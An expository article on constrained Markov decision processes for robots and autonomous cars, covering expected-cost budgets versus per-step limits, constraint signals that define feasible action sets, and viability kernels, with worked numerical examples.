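# Constrained Markov decision processes with state-dependent feasible actions in robotics and driving

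## Markov decision processes, cost budgets and limits at every step

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, collects reward for them and must stay within stated limits. It adds these limits to the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Researchers use both models in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trying actions and observing the results. In robotics and driving, the limits may apply to the distance to a person, the torque in a joint or the speed on a road.

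A Markov decision process can include limits in two ways. A budget caps the average of some cost over many runs. A state-by-state limit removes actions from particular states, so each state has its own set of feasible actions. For example, a robot arm is not allowed to move at full speed when a person is a metre away, regardless of what it does before or after. Such limits work only if every state the machine can enter has at least one feasible action.

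### The model without limits

A cart that carries parts from a store to a workbench can be modelled as a Markov decision process. Its *state* s is everything that matters for the next decision, which here means its position, speed and load. An *action* a is something it can do in that state, such as turning left or waiting. The *transition probabilities* P(s′|s,a) give the chance of each next state s′ after the cart takes action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that these chances depend only on s and a, so if the cart's history matters (for example, because the motor is still hot from the last trip), the modeller has to include that history in the state. The *reward* r(s,a) is a number for how good the step was.

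In a Markov decision process, the available actions can depend on the state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, defines the model with a list of available state–action pairs that includes at least one action for every state. For example, when a cart is at the end of a corridor, the list omits "forward" for that state. Safety rules can remove more pairs from the list.

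A *policy* is a rule for choosing, which gives each action a probability in each state. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones, through a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. The *value function* V(s) is the discounted reward that a policy collects on average from state s:

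V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The *action-value function* Q(s,a) is the same average for a cart that takes action a first and follows the policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

Suppose the cart stands at a fork. The fast route earns 10, the slow route earns 6, and the trip ends at the bench. For a policy that always drives fast, Q(fork, fast) is 10 and Q(fork, slow) is 6. Waiting one step earns nothing, so with a discount factor of 0.9, Q(fork, wait) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state. In a finite MDP with discounting, some policy without memory or randomness is optimal from every starting state. Under a cost budget, the best policy may need to choose actions at random, and it may depend on the starting state.

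### A budget on expected cost

Altman, in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), set out the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. One cost becomes the thing to minimise and each of the others gets an upper bound. Work on safe reinforcement learning mostly turns the sign of the first cost round and keeps the structure. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it in this form:

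maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here c(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and d is the budget. A problem with several costs has a budget for each. The expectation averages over the randomness in both the policy's choices and the behaviour of the world.

Suppose the fast route has a collision probability of 0.05 and the slow route has none. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the budget is d = 0.01. The fast route's average reward of 10 already accounts for collisions. We can ignore waiting because it only causes delay. If the cart takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.05p. The budget limits p to at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Reward rises with p, so the best policy takes the fast route on 20% of trips, for an average reward of 6.8.

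Over 10,000 trips, that comes to about 2,000 fast ones and 100 collisions, which is exactly on budget. But a person in the aisle during a fast trip faces a 5% risk, five times the budget figure. The 8,000 safe trips lower the average risk without lowering that person's. The budget never forbids the fast route at the fork, whereas a rule that no step may carry any risk of collision does. Under that rule, the cart always drives slowly and earns 6 per trip, which is 0.8, or about 12%, less than under the budget.

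Discounting loosens the budget further. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if entering a failure state has a cost of 1, the expected cost is a *discounted* probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 100 steps counts as only 0.37, so a budget of 0.01 allows a 2.7% chance of a collision at that step.

The coin toss at the fork illustrates a general result. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M limits has an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With one budget, the agent therefore needs to mix two actions in at most one state.

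*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a still smaller example. An agent starts in state L or state R, and only its first step counts. In R it can only stay, which earns 1 on both of two reward scales. In L it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main scale and −1 on the other. The average on the other scale must not fall below zero. If the agent starts in L three times out of four, its best policy there is to stay with probability 2/3. This earns 0.5 on average on the main scale, twice what the best policy without randomness earns. If it starts in L three times out of five, the probability of staying drops to 1/3, and if it starts in R at least half the time, it can always move. What the agent may do in L therefore depends on how often it starts in R, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to tell from a state alone which actions are acceptable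 in it.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) points out that limits on expected state–action frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits on each sample path, or single run, avoid this problem.

Randomisation is also hard to defend in practice, according to the same blog post, in applications such as autonomous driving, where somebody will have to explain why the car acted differently on different days. But ruling it out makes the problem harder to solve. Checking whether any policy without randomness meets the budgets is NP-hard, and no known method does it efficiently for every large model. For the cart, the check is trivial and gives the slow route.

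### When the budget is zero

The two forms of limit coincide in one case. Suppose that costs are never negative and that d = 0, and write C for the total discounted cost of a run. For any positive number ε, Markov's inequality gives

P(C ≥ ε) ≤ E[C]/ε = 0

So C is zero with probability one. Because costs are never negative, the cost at every step is also zero with probability one. For the cart, d = 0 forces p = 0, which leaves the slow route. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence in a proof. Its damage signal is always 0 or 1, so the expected total damage is zero exactly when the probability of any damage is zero.

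The nonnegative costs and the zero budget both matter. If the cost function gives credits, such as −1 for keeping well clear of people, a run with a collision can still total zero. With any positive budget, the cart can again choose its route at random. At d = 0.0001, for example, it may take the fast route once in 500 trips. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the zero budget as a limiting class of CMDPs, outside the generic case. A zero budget is awkward for standard algorithms because the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers (weights that turn costs into penalties) assumes that some policy is strictly under budget, and no policy can have a total cost below zero.

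### Four kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to express a limit. Four kinds of limit show most of the differences that matter for robots and cars. Each is given here with its effect on the cart's fast route when the permitted level is 0.01.

| Limit | Condition | Fast route at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | The average cost of a whole run is at most d | Available on 20% of trips |
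| Per step, in expectation | The average cost at each step is at most that step's threshold | Available on 20% of trips |
| Per step, with a stated probability | In each state, the chosen action breaks the rule with probability at most δ | Unavailable, since 0.05 > 0.01 |
| Per step, always | The cost at every step stays within its threshold with probability one | Unavailable |

The 20/80 mixture passes the limit at every step in the second row because, in the formal version that Wachi and colleagues give, the average at each step is still taken over the policy's random choices. The mixture can pass a chance limit for the same reason. If the probability includes the policy's random choice, the mixture has a collision probability of exactly 0.01, which is within the limit. To remove an action from a state, the condition has to apply to that action in that state.

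A stated probability also needs a stated period, because a risk of 0.001 per step becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) therefore require the robot to stay inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. They enforce this with a budget on the expected number of unsafe steps. The chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that number, so capping it at δ is enough when γ = 1 (discounting adds a small error, which they bound). A ten-second episode at 50 decisions a second has about 500 steps, so a δ of 1% allows an average risk of 0.00002 per step.

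Capping the expected number of unsafe steps at 0.01 also keeps the probability of a fall at or below 1%, but the converse is false. A robot that falls in 0.5% of runs and then lies on the floor for 100 steps meets the 1% limit on falling, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the cap.

Mestres and colleagues used the budget version in their experiments because learning tended to stall when they imposed the probability limit directly, possibly because a pass or fail for each run carries little information. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk with its base at least 0.67 m above the floor and its tilt within set angles. In simulation, the policy broke these limits much less often than one trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and eventually earned comparable reward. Some conditions of their proofs did not hold in these experiments, so the results are good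 evidence about that robot and those tasks but weaker evidence for the guarantee.

Replacing a budget for a whole run with a limit on each step can also rule out policies that meet the budget. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in many applications, including robot motion planning, safety is more naturally defined over a whole trajectory than over particular states and actions. They examine the obvious conversion, which divides the budget by the maximum number of steps. Any policy that obeys the resulting limit at every step also obeys the budget, but the limit can be far stricter. For example, a route of 100 steps with a risk of 0.01 at one narrow doorway and none elsewhere meets a total budget of 0.01 but violates a limit of 0.0001 per step, so the robot never goes through the door.

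### Which limit suits which cost

The case for the last two rows of the table is strong when the harm is physical. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass is on a stable surface. Whether releasing it is acceptable depends on the state at that moment, and many safe releases do not make up for one broken glass. Collision avoidance in a car has the same structure. Kushwaha and colleagues add the altitude corridor of a drone and the torque limit on a robot's joint, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. The threshold may also change along the way, as a speed limit does from road to road.

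Oh and colleagues object to CMDPs in general because a policy can stay within its expected-cost budget and still fail catastrophically on rare individual runs. They contrast this with how engineers specify an autonomous system, by naming the operating conditions under which a given class of failure must *never* occur. An average over runs cannot show that a system meets this requirement.

The choice between a limit that holds with a stated probability and one that always holds depends largely on how the engineer models disturbances. If sensor error is modeled as a bell curve, which has no largest value, nearly every movement close to a person carries some tiny chance of contact, and a limit that must always hold would rule out nearly every movement. The engineer can then accept a small stated probability of contact, or put a bound on the error and require safety for every error within it.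 The second option gives a stronger guarantee, but only as long as the bound is correct. Wachi and colleagues observe that policies under limits that must hold with probability one usually earn less reward, as the cart did.

Energy and wear are different, because using less in one place makes up for using more in another. If a cart has 100 units of charge for ten trips, a cap of 10 units per trip forbids a trip that needs 14, even when the other nine need only 8 each and the total is 86. A budget of 100 units for all ten trips would allow it. Kushwaha and colleagues list maintenance costs in manufacturing and communication load in drone swarms among the costs that suit a budget. Many machines need both a budget and a limit at every step. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) describe a transmitter that can reduce delay by using more power, under one limit on its average power and another on its peak.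 A robot's motor needs similar limits on torque, because sustained torque heats it over minutes and a single spike can strip a gear.

Some budgets, however, must hold in every run. A cart whose battery lasts long enough on average can still stop in the aisle. Castellano and colleagues study such limits, where the total damage must stay within a cap Δ with probability one, and show that a policy that looks only at the ordinary state can do badly. In their example, going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. The best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory cannot track how much damage it has already done, so the only safe one goes right immediately.

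They solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. Each action in each state then has a minimum budget, the smallest amount that lets the agent take the action and still be sure of finishing within the cap. The action is available exactly when the remaining budget is at least that large. Wachi and colleagues prove a similar conversion for discounted costs, in which the remaining budget is reduced by each cost and rescaled by the discount factor at every step. Both conversions turn a cap on the whole run into a rule about which actions are available in each state. For example, if a route from the fork needs 9 units of charge, the cart can take it with 12 units left but not with 8, because the same fork with a different remaining charge is a different state.

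## How constraint signals determine the actions allowed in a state

A *constraint signal* is a function c(s,a) that scores action a in state s against one rule. Each signal has a threshold β, and an action passes the rule if its score is at most β. If A is the set of all actions, the ones that pass rule k in state s are

Sₖ(s) = { a ∈ A : cₖ(s,a) ≤ βₖ }

The *feasible action set* S(s) contains the actions that pass every rule, so it is the intersection of the sets for the single rules:

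S(s) = S₁(s) ∩ S₂(s) ∩ … ∩ S_N(s)

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for a car that learns when to change lanes. The definition also works for the parts cart. Suppose the cart can drive at 0, 1 or 2 m/s. One signal equals the cart's speed when a person is within 3 m and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 1. Another is 1 if the cart stands still in front of a fire door and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 0. When the cart is in front of the fire door and a person is within 3 m, the first constraint allows {0, 1} and the second allows {1, 2}, so the cart can only drive at 1 m/s.

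When an action must satisfy every rule, adding a rule can only shrink the feasible set, and a good score on one rule never makes up for a bad score on another. Designers sometimes add several signals together and apply one threshold to the sum. With a threshold of zero, this gives the same feasible set as separate zero thresholds only if no signal can be negative, because a negative signal could offset a positive one. A zero budget requires nonnegative costs for the same reason.

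Hochuli, Miele and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a CMDP with limits on every step is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with state-dependent action sets. The usual value functions still apply, but the agent maximizes Q only over S(s), the set of actions allowed in state s. Kushwaha and colleagues describe another encoding, in which any violation leads to a failure state that carries a heavy penalty and that the agent cannot leave. The forbidden action remains available, and the agent avoids it only if the penalty is large enough.

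### Kinds of signal

A yes-or-no signal is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. A graded signal also measures how far the action is from breaking the rule or how badly it breaks it. For a rule that a robot must stay at least 1 m from people, the graded signal is 1 minus the distance in metres, and an action is allowed if its signal is at most 0. A distance of 1.2 m gives −0.2 and a distance of 0.7 m gives 0.3. Both kinds of signal allow the same actions, but a graded one is more useful for training because it shows which of two bad actions is closer to acceptable.

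*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) adds up the amounts by which an action exceeds its limits and trains a neural network to generate actions with a probability proportional to e^(−1000 × violation). A violation of 0.001 cuts the target probability to 37% of that of a feasible action, and a violation of 0.01 cuts it to 0.005%. The network can learn from these scores without examples of feasible actions. However, an excess of 0.01 counts the same in metres as in radians, so the designer has to put the signals on a sensible common scale.

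Some rules concern the action itself, such as a limit on torque. Others concern the state that the action leads to, and the designer has to turn them into rules about the action. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms with a simulator. An action is a small change in the joint angles. The simulator puts a virtual copy of the arm into the new position and returns 1 if the arm touches itself or an object, and 0 otherwise. The safe actions are those for which it returns 0.

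Brahmanage and colleagues use an approximation instead, which they take from earlier work. It treats the next score as a linear function of the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s)·a ≤ 0

Suppose the cart is 1.4 m from a person and has to stay 1 m away, so the present score is −0.4. Driving forward at speed a for half a second closes the distance by 0.5a metres, so the condition is −0.4 + 0.5a ≤ 0, which allows any speed up to 0.8 m/s. But if the person also steps 0.3 m towards the cart, a cart at 0.8 m/s ends up 0.7 m away and breaks the rule. The accuracy of a signal on the next state therefore depends on how accurately the motion of the cart, the person and anything else that moves is predicted.

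Forbidden actions also differ from physically impossible ones. Beaudin and colleagues first limit each action to the largest change that the joints may make in one step, then look for safe actions within that range. The order matters because a machine that receives an impossible command does something else. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026) write in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* that a command exceeding a joint's rate limit may be silently dropped, trip the overcurrent protection or permanently damage the joint. In each case, the robot does not carry out the action that was checked against the constraint signals. The same problem occurs if a car's planned braking is 8 m/s² on a wet road where its tyres can manage only 4 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car needs 50 m to stop instead of the planned 25 m.

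### A lane change on a motorway

The car of Kalweit and colleagues has three actions: keep lane, move left and move right. It makes a decision every two seconds. A separate controller handles acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The reward is 1 minus the relative difference between the car's speed and its desired speed, so a car that wants to drive at 30 m/s and is doing 24 m/s earns 0.8. The reward contains nothing about collisions, traffic law or comfort, which the signals cover:

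- **Unsafe change.** The signal is 1 if a planner predicts that the action is unsafe. The planner assumes that speeds stay constant and checks the time gaps between vehicles.
- **Leaving the road.** The signal is 1 if the action would take the car beyond the outermost lane on either side.
- **Keeping right.** The signal is 1 for any action other than "right" if the car could drive at its desired speed for more than 10 seconds, both in its own lane and in the lane to the right, before reaching the next vehicle. German traffic law has a similar rule.
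- **Needless move left.** The signal is 1 for "left" if the car's own lane and the lane to the left are both free for more than 10 seconds.
- **Comfort.** The signal is the predicted number of lane changes over the next five decisions, or ten seconds, and its threshold is 2.

Consider a car in the middle of three lanes with a desired speed of 30 m/s. The next vehicle in its lane is 150 m ahead, travelling at 20 m/s, so at that desired speed the car would reach it in 150/(30 − 20) = 15 seconds. In the right lane, it would reach a lorry 160 m ahead, travelling at 22 m/s, in 20 seconds. In the left lane, it would reach the next car, 90 m ahead at 27 m/s, in 30 seconds, but another car is approaching from 15 m behind at 38 m/s. The comfort values below are invented for the example.

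| Signal | Keep lane | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving the road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needless move left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted lane changes (limit 2) | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Four signals remove "left", one removes "keep lane", and only "right" remains. The car moves right whatever its reward function favours.

If the lorry is only 56 m ahead, the car will reach it in 7 seconds and the keep-right rule no longer applies. "Keep lane" and "right" both pass the yes-or-no signals. But a car that moves right may soon pull out again to pass the lorry and then return, making three lane changes in ten seconds. If the predicted number of lane changes for "right" rises to 3, the comfort limit rules out that action and the car stays in its lane.

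If the lorry is back at 160 m and another car is just behind in the right lane, moving right is unsafe. The keep-right rule then allows only "right", which the safety rule forbids. Kalweit and colleagues resolve this conflict by giving safety priority.

The safety signal depends on two assumptions. The first is that the car behind won't speed up. If it does, the planner's forecast is wrong. The second is that "keep lane" is always safe, which Kalweit and colleagues assume because the other controller manages the distance to the car ahead. If another car cuts in too closely for this controller to brake in time, no signal registers the danger.

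### Signals that cover several steps

An unsafe change is a matter of one action, but the number of lane changes in ten seconds also depends on actions that the car has yet to choose. Kalweit and colleagues predict this number with a value function that stops after H steps. Let j be 1 if the car changes lanes at a step and 0 if it does not. For a policy π, the predicted count is

J₁(s,a) = E[ j ]

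J_h(s,a) = E[ j + J_{h−1}(s′, π(s′)) ] for h = 2, …, H

The one-step count is 1 if the action is a lane change and 0 otherwise. The two-step count adds any lane change the policy would make in the next state, and the count continues this way up to H = 5. The policy's action π(s′) is the one with the highest Q among those that pass the rules in s′. The comfort rule then removes every action with J₅(s,a) > 2.

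The sum has a fixed number of terms, so it needs no discounting, and the threshold can be read directly as two lane changes. With discounting, the same two changes would score differently depending on when they happened. The method also works for other quantities, such as speed. In an alternative version of the comfort rule, j is the change in speed at each step, so the sum is the speed in ten seconds minus the current speed. An optional lane change is allowed only if this difference is at least 0.25 m/s.

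The feasible set now depends on the policy. Suppose that one policy moves left to overtake and stays there, while another moves left, then right, then left again. In the same traffic, "left" has a count of 1 under the first policy and 3 under the second, so the rule allows it only under the first. The second policy rules out the action because of the lane changes that policy would make afterward, even though the car could move left and stay there.

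The set of allowed actions changes as the policy changes during training. Kalweit and colleagues argue that alternating between computing the counts and improving the policy converges to the best deterministic policy. Their proof of this convergence relies on a standard result for MDPs with fixed action sets. In their procedure the allowed actions vary with the policy, so the result does not carry over without further argument. A car that drops "left" early in training may never learn that moving left and staying there would have been better.

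The count is also an average, so an action after which the car changes lanes once or three times with equal probability has a count of 2 and is allowed. The comfort rule is in effect a small expected-cost budget that the car checks again at every decision, and single runs can exceed it just as they can exceed a budget for a whole trip.

A rule on the immediate action avoids these complications. An engineer can evaluate "never leave the road" for every state before training begins, and the result doesn't depend on what the car learns. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes a similar distinction for states. Its *safe set* contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, and its *feasible set* contains those from which a given policy will keep satisfying them. If a cart needs a metre to stop and is driving at full speed towards a wall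 half a metre away, it is in the safe set but not in the feasible set of any policy.

### Continuous actions

With three actions, a computer can check each in turn. A robot arm with a dozen joints has infinitely many actions, so researchers describe the feasible set with inequalities. Brahmanage and colleagues write the problem as

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] subject to aₜ ∈ S(sₜ) at every step

S(s) = { a ∈ A : gᵢ(a,s) ≤ 0 for every i, and hⱼ(a,s) = 0 for every j }

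This model is an *action-constrained MDP*. Setting g = c − β turns any constraint signal into an inequality of this kind. The equalities express exact requirements, such as two arms holding a tray at the same height. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) uses the same form for operations research problems, where some parts of an action must be whole numbers and depend on one another. For example, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten carts to ten jobs, one cart per job, even though each cart has at most ten options.

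The simplest continuous set is an interval. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, calculate one for a car's speed. They require that if the car in front brakes as hard as it can until it stops, the car behind can do the same and still keep a minimum distance. If the leader's speed is v_L, the gap is Δx, the minimum distance is Δx_safe and both cars can brake at b, the highest permitted speed is

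v_max = √( v_L² + 2b(Δx − Δx_safe) )

For v_L = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², a gap of 50 m and a minimum of 10 m, the limit on the follower's speed is √800, or about 28.3 m/s. At that speed the follower needs 80 m to stop and the leader needs 40 m, so the gap closes by 40 m to the 10 m minimum. If the initial gap is 30 m, the limit falls to 24.5 m/s. With several vehicles ahead, the lowest limit applies.

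The formula leaves out the follower's reaction time. At 28.3 m/s, a half-second delay adds 14 m to the stopping distance, which is more than the 10 m margin, so the cars collide. The policy cannot exceed this hard bound, but whether the bound prevents a crash depends on the braking model.

An interval limits each part of an action separately. A *polytope*, a flat-sided region defined by linear inequalities Ax ≤ b, can also constrain several parts together. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses polytopes for robot arms whose controllers turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into a series of joint positions. Fixed limits keep each joint within its range. Speed limits restrict how far each position can be from the previous one, starting from the joint's current position.

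Suppose a joint is at 1.0 radian, can move by at most 0.1 per step and must stay below 1.15. The next position x₁ has to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If x₁ is 1.1, the position after that can be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.15. If x₁ is 0.9, it can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0. Because the second range depends on x₁, two separate intervals can't describe exactly the allowed combinations.

Ma and colleagues derived their limits largely from the smallest and largest values in recorded demonstrations, which can make a limit too loose. In a shoe-placing task, the speed limit for one joint was 3.98 radians per step, more than half a turn, so it excluded almost no actions. The same joint had limits between 0.01 and 0.15 radians per step in the other three tasks.

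The shape of the feasible action set also affects how much freedom a robot has. Limits on how fast each joint can move form a box around the previous command. Liao and colleagues compare this box with a ball, which some earlier methods use because it is easier to handle. The ball must fit inside the box, so its radius can be no larger than the limit of the slowest joint. For a simulated four-legged robot with four joints limited to 0.2 per step and four limited to 0.5, their formula implies that the ball fills only about 0.04% of the box, so using the ball excludes nearly all the feasible actions.

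Some feasible sets consist of separate pieces. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right but not through the middle. De Cooman and colleagues allow only one interval, so their car has to use the safe interval nearest its current position. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, cover separate pieces with multiple intervals, but the number they need grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. They take the feasible set in each state as given, so someone still has to write correct constraint signals.

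### What the state has to record

A constraint signal c(s,a) can depend only on the information in s and a. For example, Liao and colleagues limit the difference between consecutive joint commands. The robot's position alone is not enough to check this limit, so they add the previous command to the state.

The same remedy fixes a weakness in the comfort rule for lane changes, which counts only future changes. Suppose a car has just changed lanes twice, as predicted, when the vehicle ahead brakes unexpectedly. The count restarts from zero, so the rule allows a third change. If the state instead records whether the car changed lanes at each of the last four decisions, the rule becomes a yes-or-no signal that removes "left" and "right" when two of the four were lane changes. This version holds in every run and does not depend on the policy, but it requires a larger state, with 11 possible histories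 for each traffic scene.

Limits on a whole run also require memory in the state, like the cart's remaining charge. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds two variables to the state. One tracks the run's history, and the other is 1 only at the first step that breaks the limit. The second variable adds up to 0 or 1 over a run, so the average of this total over runs is the probability of any violation. A robot that falls and lies on the floor for 100 steps counts as one violation, not 100. For limits on a running total that must hold at every step, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites work by McMahan and Zhu, who add that total to the state.

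*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) handles rules about the order of events by adding the current stage of the task to the state. It translates a formal description of the task into an automaton, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. Each stage has a condition that must stay true, and violating it leads to a stage from which the robot can no longer complete the task. For example, a robot that may move fast with an empty gripper but not while carrying a glass would need at least two stages, and its feasible actions would differ between them even at the same position and speed.

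Memory does not help with something the sensors have never detected. De Cooman and colleagues check only the vehicles visible to the car, so a pedestrian behind a parked van has no effect on the speed limit their method sets. Beaudin and colleagues base their signals on each object's position and size but not its speed, so the signals suit a cluttered table better than a moving person. Their robot's policy may work from camera images while the safety check uses a separate list of objects. The check ignores any object missing from that list, even if it is clearly visible in the image.

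A designer can instead tie the rule to something the car does detect, such as the van. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a rule-based driver slows to 4 m/s before its front bumper reaches the object that blocks the view. If a pedestrian appears, the driver reacts after half a second and can then brake at up to 8 m/s². At 4 m/s, it needs at least 3 m to stop (2 m for the reaction and 1 m for braking), compared with more than 11 m at 10 m/s. The driver slows the same way when nobody is behind the van, because the two situations look identical until someone steps out.

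Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, apply a similar idea to junctions with a blocked view. They assume that a phantom vehicle is waiting out of sight, compute its reachable set, which is every position it could occupy within a given time, and use this set to derive a speed limit for the autonomous car. For example, a phantom 30 m from the junction that can drive at up to 15 m/s could arrive in two seconds. The limit's safety depends on the assumed top speed, since a real car doing 20 m/s would arrive in 1.5 seconds.

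## Why every state must keep a safe action

A speed limit at a blind junction ensures that the car can stop if another vehicle comes into view. Most constraint signals cover only the next step, so a machine can satisfy all of them and still reach a state where every action breaks a rule. To prevent this, every state the machine enters must have at least one feasible action that leads only to states that meet this same requirement.

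In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer from demonstrations which constraints the demonstrator obeyed. They call a state whose constraints leave no action an *empty state*. Any run that reaches one is invalid, so they also remove the actions that lead there. This can empty further states, so they repeat the step until nothing changes.

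Suppose a one-way aisle ends at a fire door that a parts cart cannot pass, and the cart must not stand still in the aisle because people may need it as an escape route. The cart then has no permitted action in the last cell of the aisle. The only action in the cell before it is "forward", which leads to the last cell, so that action must be removed too. The same applies to every cell back to the entrance, so the rules about what the cart may do inside the aisle also prohibit it from entering.

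A state can also have several allowed actions, none of which can prevent a failure, such as when a cart needs a metre to stop but is half a metre from a wall.

### The viability kernel

A set of states Ω is a *controlled invariant set* if every state in it has an allowed action after which the system is certain to be in Ω again. The *viability kernel* Ω* is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure state, such as a collision. A largest one exists because the union of two such sets is another one: each state keeps the action it already had. For a state in the kernel, the *safe action set* is

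A_safe(s) = { a ∈ S(s) : every s′ with P(s′|s,a) > 0 is in Ω* }

Oh and colleagues define the safe action set in the same way, but they choose from all actions rather than only those in S(s). When the choice is restricted to S(s), an emergency stop that exceeds a torque limit does not count as a safe action.

If a system starts in the kernel, its state has at least one safe action by definition. Any safe action leads to another state in the kernel, whatever the random outcome. By induction, a system that keeps taking safe actions stays in the kernel at every step, and so never reaches a failure state, because the kernel contains none.

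The argument holds for every safe action, so the agent can choose the one with the highest expected reward. It also holds for any smaller controlled invariant set inside the kernel. A robot that stays in such a set is just as safe, but it has fewer states it can visit and actions it can take.

Having a safe action in every state does not guarantee progress. *The region of inevitable collision* describes a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. The car is safe because it can stop and stay there forever without a collision, but it is stuck. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, therefore also compute a *reach-avoid set*, the states from which a system can reach a target without failing on the way. This set does not guarantee safety after the system reaches the target.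 For example, a cart could reach its bench too fast to stop before hitting a wall just behind it. To rule this out, the designer has to choose a target inside the kernel.

### Finding the kernel by deletion

When the number of states is finite, a simple algorithm finds the kernel. Let K₀ be the set of all states that are not failures. Each pass keeps only the states that still have a way to stay in the set:

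K_{n+1} = { s ∈ K_n : some a ∈ S(s) has all its possible successors in K_n }

The algorithm stops when a pass deletes nothing. This must happen eventually, since every earlier pass deletes at least one state. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set. It is the largest one without failures, because every state in the kernel has an action that leads back into the kernel, so no pass deletes it.

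Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall. Its state is (d,v), where d is the gap to the wall and v is the vehicle's speed, a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step, the vehicle changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 within that range and then moves forward by the new speed. It fails if d falls below 0.

In the first pass, the algorithm deletes (0,2), (0,3) and (1,3). From (0,2), for example, the vehicle still has a speed of 1 even after braking, but it has no room to move. The state (2,3) remains after this pass because the vehicle can brake to (0,2), which is not itself a failure. The second pass deletes (2,3) because (0,2) has been deleted. The third pass deletes nothing.

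| Speed | Gaps deleted in pass one | Gaps deleted in pass two | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 1 | None | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | None | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | 3 |

A vehicle at speed v that brakes at every step moves v − 1, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v − 1)/2. The kernel therefore contains the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The kernel also shows which actions are safe. In (3,2), accelerating takes the vehicle to (0,3). A check of the next state alone allows this action because the vehicle has not yet hit the wall, but a crash is unavoidable from (0,3). The next table compares this one-step check with the safe action set at speed 2.

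| Gap at speed 2 | Actions that pass a one-step check | Safe action set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | Brake, keep speed | Brake |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Brake, keep speed, accelerate | Brake, keep speed |
| 6 or more | Brake, keep speed, accelerate | Brake, keep speed, accelerate |

Looking two steps ahead catches the mistake at gaps of 3 and 4 but not at 5, where accelerating leads to (2,3) and the crash comes a step later. Faster vehicles need a longer lookahead. The deletion algorithm doesn't require choosing a lookahead length, because it runs until its result stops changing.

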